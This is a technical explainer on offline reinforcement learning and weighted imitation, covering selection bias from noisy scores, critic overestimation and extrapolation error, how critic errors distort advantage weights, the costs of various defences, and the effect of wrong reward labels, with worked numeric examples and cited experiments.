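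Shrinkage changes the ranking only when reliabilities differ. In the example with steady and erratic operators, quality has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the reliability r is 0.5 for steady operators and 0.027 for erratic ones. Shrinkage lowers a steady operator's score of 1 to 0.75 and an erratic operator's score of 4 to 0.59. If the engineer keeps the top 14% by shrunken score, nearly all of them come from steady operators, and the average quality of the kept demonstrations rises from 0.08 to almost 1.

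That example makes the method look better than it is, because the reliable operators are also the good ones. If the erratic operators had quality 1 and the steady ones 0, the top 14% by raw score would average almost 1 in quality, while the top 14% by corrected score would average 0.68. Shrinkage assumes that a score's reliability is unrelated to quality. When each operator has recorded many attempts, estimating each operator's average separately is safer. The engineer also has to know who made each recording, and many datasets don't include that.

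Another remedy is to score the selected demonstrations again on fresh attempts, by replaying them in a simulator or asking the same operator to repeat the task. The new scores contain new luck, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the selected group's quality, as long as nobody uses them to select again. Denrell and colleagues prove that each round of selection increases average skill, even with Cauchy errors, if the errors are redrawn every round from the same distribution for everyone.

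Averaging each demonstration's old and new scores also improves the selection. In the equal-noise case, it raises r from 0.5 to 0.67 and the quality of the top 10% from 1.24 to 1.43. Rescoring only the top 30% gives most of this gain, since few demonstrations below that would reach the top 10% on the averaged score.

When some operators are steady and others erratic, requiring a demonstration to score above 2 on two occasions gives a worse selection than requiring it once. About 6% of erratic demonstrations pass both tests, but only 0.05% of steady ones do, so more than 99% of those selected are erratic. Averaging repeated scores works better. The top 14% of demonstrations by average score have an average quality of 0.56 with 9 scores each and 0.87 with 25.

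A milder cutoff takes no extra work and limits the damage, but it can sacrifice much of the quality gained by filtering. Keeping the top half instead of the top 10% would cut quality in the equal-noise case from 1.24 to 0.56, while the best filter in the unequal case keeps about 70%, so no fixed percentage suits both. An engineer can find out which case applies by rescoring a sample at several cutoffs. In the unequal case, 100 fresh scores from the top 14% would average about 0.1, give or take 0.3, far below the original 3.66.

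Rescoring exposes only luck, because a critic or label error that is the same for every copy of an action will also affect the new scores.

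## Why a learned critic overrates untried actions

When a critic is wrong, its estimates tend to be too high because of the targets it is trained on.

### Learning from its own predictions

An engineer could train a critic on recorded returns, but those contain luck. Most critics instead learn from single steps. Each example consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Training moves the critic's estimate of Q(s,a) towards the target

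r + γ · Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is some action in the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Q(s′,a′) is the critic's own prediction, so the critic learns from its later predictions. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping lets a critic combine steps from different attempts, and it can also make learning faster. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested learners that start from recordings and then continue by practising. On a simulated running task, methods that relied on recorded returns were about ten times slower than methods that bootstrapped.

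An error in Q(s′,a′) becomes part of the target for the action before it, and then for the action before that. How much harm this does depends on how the algorithm chooses a′.

### The highest of several noisy ratings

Q-learning computes its training target from the highest-rated action, because a good decision-maker would take the best action available. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the critic's ratings have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten ratings then averages 1.54, so the winner's curse inflates the training target.

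Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If n actions are equally good, the target is too high by an average of

γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With ten actions and the same standard deviation of 1, the bias is 1.42 before discounting. It is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is better than the others by more than the errors can offset. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are good.

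A critic's overestimates build up because it uses each inflated value to compute the next one. If all ten actions lead back to the same state and the errors are redrawn in every round, the bias b converges to the solution of b = γ · (b + 1.54), where γ is the discount factor and 1.54 is the expected value of the largest of the ten errors. With γ = 0.95, b is about 29, even though every action's true value is 0.

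*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how far Q-learning can overrate actions, using a simulated roulette table. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. After 100,000 rounds of training, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets were all overvalued by nearly the same amount, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error. The comparison with walking away was wrong by more than $22. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced the values to about $9.60.

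Van Hasselt's remedy trains two critics on separate experience. One picks the action that looks best and the other estimates its value, so the luck that made the action look best doesn't affect the estimate. However, this estimate can be too low on average if the actions differ in value and the first critic sometimes picks the wrong one.

If the critic keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, unlimited experience removes the bias. A neural network has to generalise between states, so some error usually remains. Thrun and Schwartz worked out how small this error must be in an unfavourable case, where the critic has learned everything correctly except the first step of a route. If the reward at the goal is 1, the route takes 60 steps and each state has five actions, ε has to be below 0.0094. In their robot simulations, some learned values were too high by 10 or more, although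 no attempt could earn more than 1.

### Actions that nobody recorded

More data about an action usually reduces the error in its rating. If nobody took the action, there are no data to do this, but a neural network still outputs a number for it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy to choose whatever the critic rates highest. The learner had to work from data that another DDPG agent collected, and it could not try anything itself. The three datasets were:

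- everything the other agent did in a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation added to its actions;
- the other agent's experience as it came in, with both agents training on exactly the same data;
- a million steps by an agent that had already finished training, used as an expert.

The learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and only one of them chose the actions. The gap still appeared in every trial. Expert data didn't help either. The learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took, because the critic rated them highly.

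Extrapolation can make a critic's ratings too low or too high, but a policy that seeks high ratings tends to pick the overrated actions. A learner that can practise partly corrects this by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering the rating. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a learner with fixed recordings never gets that correction.

They also proposed a remedy, in which a second network learns what the recorded actions look like and the critic chooses only among similar actions. On every dataset, this learner did at least as well as the behaviour that produced the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found the same pattern on Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on one policy's recordings did worse than that policy. The best performers also had stable value estimates.

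### How the error reaches recorded actions

Weighted imitation trains the policy only on recorded actions, and the average-weight identity gives an action nobody took a share of zero. The critic's errors about untried actions can still affect training because the weights come from the critic, and a wrong rating for an untried action can change the score of a recorded one in two ways.

The first way is through the training target. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction, and the records contain equally many left and right turns. After a left turn, the operators went on to earn 5. A right turn leads to a loading dock, where they went on to earn 3. At the dock, the robot could also drive off the edge of the ramp. No operator ever did this, and it would earn 0, but the critic rates it 10. The turns themselves earn nothing, and the example ignores discounting.

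| How the target chooses the action at the dock | Rating of left turn | Rating of right turn |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded action | 5 | 3 |
| Drawn from a policy that drives off the ramp 10% of the time | 5 | 3.7 |
| Drawn from a policy that drives off the ramp 30% of the time | 5 | 5.1 |
| The highest-rated action | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the average rating at the junction is 7.5, so a filter for positive advantage discards every left turn and keeps every right turn, and the learner turns right. At the dock it does what the operators did, because no record shows a robot driving off the ramp, and it earns 3 instead of 5. The learner never takes the overrated action, but the critic's error still lowers its reward by leading it to the dock, where that action is available.

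The mistake doesn't show up in the training loss. The critic rates the right turn 10 and the target is also 10, so the loss for that example is zero, even though the true value is 3.

The middle rows show why it matters how far the policy strays from the data. If it drives off the ramp with probability p, the rating of the right turn is 3 + 7p, which passes 5 when p is above 29%. Under the identity, p would be zero, but a network that outputs a bell curve over steering angles, for example, gives some probability to angles that nobody used. Small probabilities also add up over a long route. If the robot passes ten places in a row, each with an untried action rated 10 that the policy takes 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of taking at least one of them, which raises the rating of the first step from 3 to 7.6.

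The critic's error on an untried action can also distort the baseline V, when the algorithm computes V by averaging the critic's ratings over actions drawn from the policy. Suppose the critic correctly rates the two turns at the junction at 5 and 3, but rates reversing, which is untried, at 10. If the policy reverses 25% of the time and otherwise turns left or right equally often, V is 5.5. Both turns then have negative advantages, and the filter discards every example from the junction. If the critic instead rated reversing at −10, V would be 0.5, both turns would pass the filter, and the learner would do plain cloning there.

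An error in the target is more dangerous than an error in the baseline because it can put a worse recorded action above a better one. An error in the baseline moves all the advantages in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

### Which methods ask about untried actions

Some weighted-imitation methods ask the critic to rate unrecorded actions, and others never do.

| Method | Next action in the critic's target | Baseline |
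|---|---|---|
| AWAC | Drawn from the current policy | Average rating of the current policy's actions |
| Critic Regularized Regression | Drawn from the current policy | Average or highest rating among actions drawn from the current policy |
| Implicit Q-Learning | None, because the target uses V(s′) | V, fitted to recorded actions only |

AWAC and Critic Regularized Regression rely on their policy staying close to the data, so that the actions they sample from the policy are mostly familiar. The evidence suggests this removes much of the error. Nair and colleagues gave a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts at the running task, and it learned about as fast as it did without them. When it started from a cloned policy, its performance got worse at first. AWAC learned reasonable behaviour from recordings alone on three real robot tasks and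 then improved with practice.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with D4PG, an algorithm that uses the same type of critic but trains its policy to choose actions the critic rates highly. On the simulated walking task, D4PG scored 939, about the same as their filtered learner. When the task was to make a simulated human body run, D4PG scored 1, while cloning scored 382 and their exponential rule scored higher still. They suggest that seeking high ratings works when the data cover the possible actions well, which is much harder with a complicated body.

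Staying close to the data did not fully remove the problem. Wang and colleagues report that overestimation raised the ratings of inferior recorded actions relative to the policy's own actions, so their method copied more of them as training went on. They also found that a baseline averaged over only a few sampled actions could let poor actions through the filter. Comparing each recorded action with the highest-rated sample is stricter, but more exposed to a single overrated action. If the policy takes such an action 10% of the time, four samples will include it 34% of the time, and then no recorded action passes. On the running task, this version kept only 2 to 5% of the actions and scored 226. They attribute the low score to discarding too much data, and the strict rule would discard a lot even with a perfect critic.

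Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, argue that keeping the policy close to the data may not be enough. Their critic never rates an unrecorded action during training, and the policy does not influence the critic. In the delivery example, the critic would never rate the ramp during training, so the 10 could not carry over to the right turn.

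### Noise among the recorded actions

The expectile loss in Implicit Q-Learning pulls V towards the higher-rated recorded actions, so if the ratings contain errors, it pulls V towards overrated actions. Suppose a state has many recorded actions, all worth 0, and their ratings have normal errors with standard deviation 1. V should be 0, but it is 0.34 with κ = 0.7, 0.86 with κ = 0.9 and 1.72 with κ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the highest value in the data as κ approaches 1. This is the intended result when the ratings are accurate, but when they contain errors, V approaches the highest rating, which may be well above that action's true value.

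This V becomes the target for the action that led to the state. If one action leads to a state with a single, well-measured option worth 0.5, and another leads to the state just described, then at κ = 0.9 the critic assigns 0.5 to the first action and 0.86 to the second, even though no unrecorded action is involved.

The errors come partly from having few records of each action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on fixed records finds the right values for a world where events are as frequent as they were in the records. If a door opens half the time but opened in both recorded attempts, the critic learns that it always opens. In a deterministic world one record of each action is enough, but in a random one even a critic that considers only recorded actions may need infinitely many.

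To reduce overrating, many methods, including Implicit Q-Learning, train two critics and use the lower of their ratings. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower error averages −0.56, which offsets some of the upward bias. But the two critics usually learn from the same records, so they can share errors. If both have learned that the door always opens, taking the lower rating doesn't correct the mistake.

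### Recent measurements

Newer algorithms still have the problem. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) calls overestimation pervasive and says that bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can make it last throughout training. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the critic's estimate and the actual return on six simulated tasks over two million training steps. Soft actor-critic and TD3, two widely used algorithms that already have safeguards against overestimation, had large, strongly fluctuating errors early in training. A method that adds further caution to TD3 clearly underestimated values on two of the tasks.

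Gao and colleagues propose to lower each rating by a random amount that grows with the critic's uncertainty, and their critic's errors were smaller and steadier. They warn that too much caution can make a good but rarely tried action look worse than a familiar one. (The numbers in their example don't show this. The better action still leads by 1.6 to 1, and its penalty would have to be above 1.1 instead of 0.5 to reverse the order.)

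All of these learners kept collecting new data, which corrects some inflated ratings, so the measurements probably understate the error of a critic trained on fixed recordings. In one test, Gao and colleagues added a random bonus, averaging 1, to one reward in fifty. Soft actor-critic did worse on two tasks but better on a third, perhaps because inflated ratings led it to explore more. A learner that only copies recordings doesn't explore, so it can't benefit in this way.

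Measuring the same gap offline is difficult because the critic estimates what the learned policy would earn, and checking that estimate requires running the policy. A cruder check needs only the records and the reward rule. Any rating above the highest possible return, like those Thrun and Schwartz saw in 1993, must be wrong. This check would miss the ramp's rating of 10 if some other task could earn that much.

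## How a critic's error becomes a wrong weight

Weighted imitation copies only recorded actions, but it can copy a bad one far too often. How often depends on the size of the critic's error relative to the temperature β.

### The factor exp(δ/β)

Suppose the critic overrates an action by δ. With exponential weights, the action's weight becomes

exp((A + δ)/β) = exp(A/β) · exp(δ/β),

so the error multiplies the correct weight by exp(δ/β). An error of one temperature (δ = β) multiplies it by 2.7, an error of two by 7.4 and an error of three by 20. Underrating works in reverse, so an action underrated by 3β keeps only a twentieth of its weight.

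The average-weight identity implies that the action's odds against any correctly rated action rise by the same factor. In the mug example, the handle grip is 0.4 better than the rim grip and makes up a quarter of the records. The table shows the handle grip's share in the learned policy when the critic overrates the rim grip.

| β | Accurate critic | Rim overrated by 0.3 | Rim overrated by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
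| 1 | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 32% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 48% | 11% |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 71% | 4% |

An error of 0.3 is smaller than the true gap, so lowering the temperature β still helps, although at β = 0.1 the handle's share is only half what it should be. An error of 0.5 reverses the ranking, so every reduction in β makes the learner worse. An engineer can't tell from the weights alone which of these columns applies.

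More copies of the rim grip don't shrink this factor if every copy has the same error. Errors that vary between copies do less harm. Like luck, they add a variance bonus, which cancels out of the identity when the errors have the same spread for every action.

Extra copies of bad actions may even increase the critic's error. Grigsby and Qi tested this on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to reverse to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. In one dataset, random actions outnumbered expert ones nine to one, and a filter on the advantage worked well. In another, the random actions were replaced with the worst possible ones, which turned the car back downhill just as it was climbing, and the learner copied them. Grigsby and Qi suspect that so many bad examples in one small region inflated the critic's ratings there.

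### How few examples decide the policy

Suppose the records contain 100 equally good actions from similar states, and the critic overrates one of them by 5β. That action gets a weight of 148 and the others get 1 each, so it accounts for 60% of the total weight.

Statisticians measure this concentration with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one example has all the weight. For the 100 actions above, it is 2.8. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses the same measure for language models that learn from reweighted examples.

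If the estimated advantages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average weight is exp(σ²/(2β²)). Squaring a weight is the same as halving β, so the average squared weight is exp(2σ²/β²). In a large dataset, the effective fraction of the data is therefore

exp(σ²/β²) / exp(2σ²/β²) = exp(−σ²/β²).

The effective sample size is 37% of the batch when σ = β and 2% when σ = 2β, or about 94 and 5 examples in a batch of 256. The heaviest 1% of examples carry 9% of the weight when σ = β, 37% when σ = 2β and 75% when σ = 3β. When so few examples carry most of the weight, their errors have little chance to average out.

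The spread σ includes the critic's errors, so errors reduce the effective fraction of the data even if they favour no action on average. Suppose the true advantages have a spread equal to the temperature β. Adding unrelated errors with the same spread doubles σ² and cuts the effective fraction from 37% to 14%. Raising the temperature by a factor of 1.41 restores the fraction to 37%, but reduces the average true advantage of the weighted data by 29%.

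Even small critic errors can produce wrong weights. A critic's ratings can vary widely between states, for instance between a robot near its goal and one far away, while the ratings of the actions available in any one state differ much less. Weights depend on those small differences, so a critic can look accurate overall and still rank the actions badly. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) uses a critic to find the moments in a robot task when a small disturbance does the most damage, then adds random noise to the critic's ratings. In one of four simulated tasks, turning a faucet, noise of 1% of the ratings' overall spread was nearly as large as the differences between actions that the method relies on.

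### What each defence costs

This example compares the defences on 1,000 recorded actions from one kind of state, with β = 1. Of these, 200 are good (a true advantage of +1), 700 are ordinary (0) and 100 are bad (−2). The critic estimates an advantage of +4 for ten of the bad actions. Its other estimates are correct except for tiny errors that put half of the ordinary actions just above zero.

| Method | Weight on the ten overrated actions | Average true advantage | Effective examples |
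|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Exponential weights, no critic errors | 0.1% | +0.41 | 725 |
| Exponential weights | 30% | −0.32 | 101 |
| Weights capped at 20 | 14% | +0.08 | 343 |
| Advantages cut off at 2 | 6% | +0.28 | 649 |
| β raised to 3 | 4% | +0.10 | 899 |
| Positive advantages only | 2% | +0.32 | 560 |

Ten errors in 1,000 make the learner worse than plain cloning. Each defence brings it back above zero, but how the defences rank would depend on the size and number of the errors.

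Capping weights at 20 has no effect until a rating exceeds 3β. Above that, all ratings get the same weight, so an action that really is better by 6β counts no more than one that is better by 3β. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot contest, clips advantages to between −2 and 2, so the heaviest example counts at most 55 times as much as the lightest. It uses the weights to decide how often training loads each video frame, which saves computation on frames that hardly count. But other parts of the network, such as one that predicts success, then see too many good frames, so *Learning to Fold* has to reweight their examples to undo the selection.

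*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) rescales the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1 before exponentiating, which keeps all weights between 1 and 20. Tang and colleagues prove that a batch of 256 then has at least 46 effective examples, however bad the critic is. In the worst case, about 12 examples still carry half the weight, and they acknowledge that the bound doesn't correct the critic's ranking. Rescaling also lets a single error shrink the weights of good actions. If the correct advantages run from 0 to 1 and one erroneous advantage is 10, the weight of the best correctly rated action drops from 20 to 1.35. And if all the actions in a batch are equally good, rescaling stretches the critic's noise over the full range of weights.

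A filter that keeps only the sign of the advantage gives an action a weight of 1 if its estimated advantage is positive, however much the critic overrates it. An error of 6 therefore does no more harm than an error that barely lifts a bad action above zero. But small errors matter when estimates are close to zero. In the example, a tiny error in the baseline can put all 700 ordinary actions slightly above zero or slightly below it. The average true advantage of the kept actions would be +0.20 in the first case and +0.86 in the second.

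Grigsby and Qi found that many recorded actions have estimated advantages close to zero, where random error in the estimate can flip the sign. One flip does little harm because the action is close to average, but many slightly poor actions can outnumber a few good ones. Suppose 100 recorded actions are better than the learner's policy by 2, 900 are worse by 0.5, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A filter that keeps actions with positive estimated advantages will keep about 98 good actions and 278 poor ones, so only 26% of them are good.

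If each action has to pass the filter twice, with independent errors each time, the share of good actions among those that pass rises to 53%. Grigsby and Qi's sampling method works partly this way, because an action usually needs a recent positive rating to be picked for training and then has to pass the filter again. On a simulated walking task with their noisiest expert data, this raised the score from 502 to 828. The method can only remove errors that change during training. Grigsby and Qi also tried a filter that rates an action several times and accepts it only if it beats the policy's own actions with statistical confidence. This did no better than the plain filter, probably because repeated ratings from one critic share that critic's mistakes.

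The filter also lets poor actions through when the baseline comes from few samples, as Wang and colleagues warned. They average the ratings of four actions drawn from the policy. If the ratings of the policy's actions have a standard deviation of s, the average of four is typically off by s/2. An action that is worse than the true baseline by s/2 then passes the filter 16% of the time, compared with 31% for a single sample and 2% for 16 samples. Exponential weights are less sensitive to this noise, because it raises the average weight of every action in the state by the same factor.

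Under their stricter filter, which uses the highest-rated of the four instead, an action exactly as good as the policy's own passes only one time in five. These are some of their scores from 2020:

| Simulated task | Plain cloning | Exponential weights | Above the average of four | Above the highest of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a spinner with a finger | 261 | 714 | 755 | 833 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
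| Walker, walking | 417 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |

The strictest filter was the best of the three on the first three tasks and the worst on the last two, and on the humanoid it did worse than plain cloning. Wang and colleagues put the cheetah among their easy tasks, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the reversal. They also tested each saved version of a policy in the simulator and reported the best one's score, which inflates the results for every method. This would hide any decline late in training, which overestimation might cause.

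Averaging five critics with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the error by √5. If a single critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2β, they alone reduce the effective sample size to 2% of the data, and averaging five critics raises it to 45%. But if all five share half of the error variance, as may happen when they learn from the same records, averaging raises it to only 9%.

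A pessimistic method instead uses the lowest of several critics' ratings or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In the 1,000-action example, taking the lower of two ratings restores the full +0.41 if the second critic rates the ten bad actions correctly, but changes nothing if it makes the same mistake. Pessimism also lowers the weight of good actions that few people tried. A penalty of 3β cuts such an action's weight to a twentieth, so the learner may ignore it, much as Gao and colleagues warned.

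Raising the temperature β shrinks the effect of both the critic's errors and the true advantages. In the example, it limits the ten bad actions to 4% of the weight but leaves an average advantage of only +0.10. With an accurate critic, the average advantage would be +0.17, less than half of what β = 1 achieves.

The best temperature is also hard to guess. Grigsby and Qi tried nine versions of exponential weighting on three simulated running tasks. One version, which rescaled the critic's output and used a temperature of 0.1, ranked first on the two-legged walker, with a score of 4,509, and last on the one-legged hopper, with 26. Because of this, they used the sign filter in the rest of their experiments. Wang and colleagues, however, saw little difference between temperatures from 0.1 to 3 on a few tasks.

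### Experiments with noisy critics and mixed data

Tang and colleagues approximated a test of pure noise by shuffling the advantages, so that each recorded action got another action's weight. On four simulated hand-manipulation tasks, the success rate was 55.3% with shuffled weights, compared with 62.2% with the correct weights and 55.9% with equal weights, which is plain cloning. Shuffling removed the benefit of weighting, but the learner still did about as well as plain cloning. The identity predicts this, because shuffled errors are unrelated to the action and so don't systematically raise the weight of any one action. Keeping the top half of the actions gave 60.2%, two points below the correct weights, but with 240 attempts behind each figure, that difference could be chance.

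Noise does even less damage when a system can switch to a fallback policy. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that follows a learned policy when a critic's value passes a threshold and a fallback policy otherwise. With noise of up to 200 times the threshold, the controller still reached the goal in every test, although its return dropped markedly at the highest noise level. A weighted learner can't switch in this way, because the critic's mistakes are already part of its policy when it acts.

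Neither experiment gave every copy of an action the same wrong rating. More data can't fix that kind of error, so the experiments provide little evidence about the worst case.

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the other side, by asking why these methods fail on mixed data. A simulated humanoid trained with AWAC learned to stand from the records of an agent that had been learning to stand, to walk or to run. When they combined the three datasets, it failed almost completely, although the combination contained everything that had worked before. Across four simulated bodies, each scored out of about 100, AWAC's total fell from 356 on single-purpose data to 276 on mixed data. Cetin and colleagues tested four explanations, in more than 50,000 experiments:

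- The policy stays too close to poor data. As a remedy, they drew 50 actions from the trained policy at test time and took the one that the critic rated highest. This raised the four-legged robot's score from 87 to 96 but lowered the humanoid's from 88 to 79.
- The networks are too small for such varied data. Larger ones raised AWAC's total from 276 to 356, which closed the gap.
- The critic overrates actions that the data barely cover. Using five critics instead of two raised the total further, to 367, and for Implicit Q-Learning it made almost no difference.
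- Unequal weights make training too noisy. Sampling examples in proportion to their weights, instead of weighting them in the loss, did no better.

Neither critic error nor a small effective sample size turned out to be the main cause. The test doesn't fully rule out critic error, since the larger networks included a somewhat larger critic, but Cetin and colleagues found that the size of the policy network mattered more. The result on sampling seems to conflict with Grigsby and Qi's large gains, but in their noisiest data an ordinary batch held very few examples worth copying, so sampling had more to correct.

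Researchers also disagree about whether weighting is the best way to use an imperfect critic. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared weighting with a method that trains the policy to choose highly rated actions while penalising it for straying from the data. That method did at least as well as weighting in 15 of 16 settings. Tang and colleagues' 2026 results slightly favour weighting. Across 12 simulated tasks with the same base policy, weighting succeeded 62.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for a method that steers the policy towards high ratings and 54.8% for plain cloning.

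*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* found no clear benefit from weighting. When a small learner is uncertain, it asks a model that interprets images and text for advice, carries out the suggested action and then learns to copy it. Weights from a critic trained on the task's own rewards are meant to reduce the influence of bad advice. Across six tasks with three training runs each, the differences between weighted and plain copying were within the variation between runs. Weighted copying scored 0.10 on a frozen-lake task and plain copying 0.18, while on a card-matching task they scored 1.00 and 0.98. Performance collapsed without any copying, but the researchers call the weighting an optional refinement.

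The timing of the advice may explain the result. The learner asked for advice in only 1% to 13% of training steps, mostly early on, when it was least certain. At that stage the critic may not have been trained on any successes, so it would have little basis for distinguishing good advice from bad. It would then give all advice nearly equal weight, which amounts to plain cloning.

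## What wrong reward labels do to the copied policy

In most of the examples so far, the recorded rewards were correct and the misleading quality signals came from luck or from the critic. In practice, a person or a program records the rewards, and some will be wrong. The harm to the copied policy depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors favour some actions over others.

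### Random errors

Suppose a labeller marks each attempt as a success or a failure and makes a mistake with probability ρ, whatever the action was. An action that truly succeeds at rate p can earn a success label by succeeding and getting the correct label, or by failing and getting the wrong one. Its labelled success rate is therefore

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

When ρ is below 0.5, 1 − 2ρ is positive and the better action keeps the higher labelled success rate. At ρ = 0.2, true rates of 0.9 and 0.5 become labelled rates of 0.74 and 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. At ρ = 0.5, every action is labelled a success half the time, and copying the labelled successes amounts to plain cloning. When ρ is above 0.5, the worse action has the higher labelled success rate.

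Mislabeled rewards can preserve the ranking of actions even when the two kinds of mistake are not equally common. Suppose the labeller marks a fraction m of successes as failures and a fraction f of failures as successes, and these fractions are the same for every action. An action with a true success rate of p then has a labelled success rate of f + (1 − m − f)p, which rises with p as long as m + f is below 1. For example, a labeller who misses 30% of successes and passes 10% of failures still ranks the actions correctly.

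Random errors make the records less informative, so an engineer needs about 3.6 times as many attempts at ρ = 0.2, and about 36 times as many at ρ = 0.4, to tell the two actions apart with the same confidence.

Wrong reward labels do more harm when success is rare. Suppose one action succeeds 3% of the time, another succeeds 1% of the time, both are equally common and 5% of labels are wrong. Then 6.8% of attempts are labeled as successes, but only 1.9% of attempts are correctly labeled as successes, so 72% of the "successes" that a filter keeps are failures. A learner that copies them picks the better action 57% of the time, compared with 75% if the labels were correct.

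### Systematic errors

Take the program that counts a lift as a success whenever the mug leaves the table. A secure grip truly succeeds 90% of the time, and when it fails the mug never moves, so the program labels it correctly. A slippery grip truly succeeds half the time. In nine out of ten of its failures the mug leaves the table and then slips, so the program passes those too. The slippery grip's labelled success rate is

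0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95,

which beats the secure grip's honest 0.90. If the two grips are equally common, 22.5% of all labels are wrong, barely more than in the random case with ρ = 0.2. The table compares the two cases by the number of true successes per 100 tries.

| Rule | Correct labels | 20% random errors | Slips counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Copy the labelled successes | 76 | 74 | 69 |
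| Exponential weights on each action's average label, β = 0.1 | 89 | 87 | 65 |
| Keep only actions with an above-average label rate | 90 | 90 | 50 |

The rules are ordered by how sharply they select. Sharper selection recovers nearly everything when the errors are random, but with the slipping mugs, each sharper rule makes the learner worse. In Russo's proxy formula, the correlation between labelled and true advantages is −1 for the mugs, and more data does not change it.

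An action with true success rate p₂ gets a higher labeled success rate than a correctly labeled action with a higher true rate p₁ only if the program passes more than (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − p₂) of the worse action's failures. When the true rates are 0.9 and 0.5, this threshold is 80%. When they are 0.9 and 0.85, it is only a third, but confusing those two actions does the learner little harm. The danger is greatest when an action is much worse and the program labels nearly all its failures as successes.

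Labelling the same attempts twice reveals random errors, because two independent labellers who are each wrong 20% of the time disagree on 32% of attempts. Like rescoring, it misses errors that both labellers make, such as those on the slipping mugs, so somebody has to check a sample of labels against what really happened. People who grade a decision by its result can make shared errors too, as can automatic graders that accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

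### Learners that did well on the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many offline learners still did well when the sign of every reward was reversed, even though this ranks everything backwards. They trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and a separate set of safety tasks. On the first two groups, each algorithm learned from the true rewards and from three wrong versions: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

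The table averages their published scores over the 15 D4RL datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Plain cloning averages 53.

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 65 | 63 | 59 |
| PSPI | 74 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 68 | 48 | 46 | 42 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 69 | 32 | 31 | 40 |

ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic where data are scarce, and both still beat cloning when every reward was negated. On data from a half-trained one-legged hopper, ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards, 94 with zeros, 92 with random rewards and 92 with negated ones, while cloning scored 53. The fifth algorithm, Decision Transformer, mostly got similar scores whatever the reward, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

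Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and how the data is collected. A recording of the hopper stops when it falls, so the data contains few or no states that follow a fall. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything the data doesn't cover, so it is trained first of all to stay within the data, which for the hopper means staying upright. In ATAC's settings, if no reward is worse than −1, receiving −1 at every step forever adds up to −100 after discounting, while the critic's targets can go as low as −200. The critic can therefore still give hopping a higher value than falling, even when every step of hopping is penalized.

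Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and their theorem states when it is enough. The theorem concerns the policies that stay within the data in the long run and are close to the best of these by the wrong reward. If all of them also do well by the true reward, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will do well too. They call data that meet this condition positively biased. In a grid-world example, the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, whereas cloning failed.

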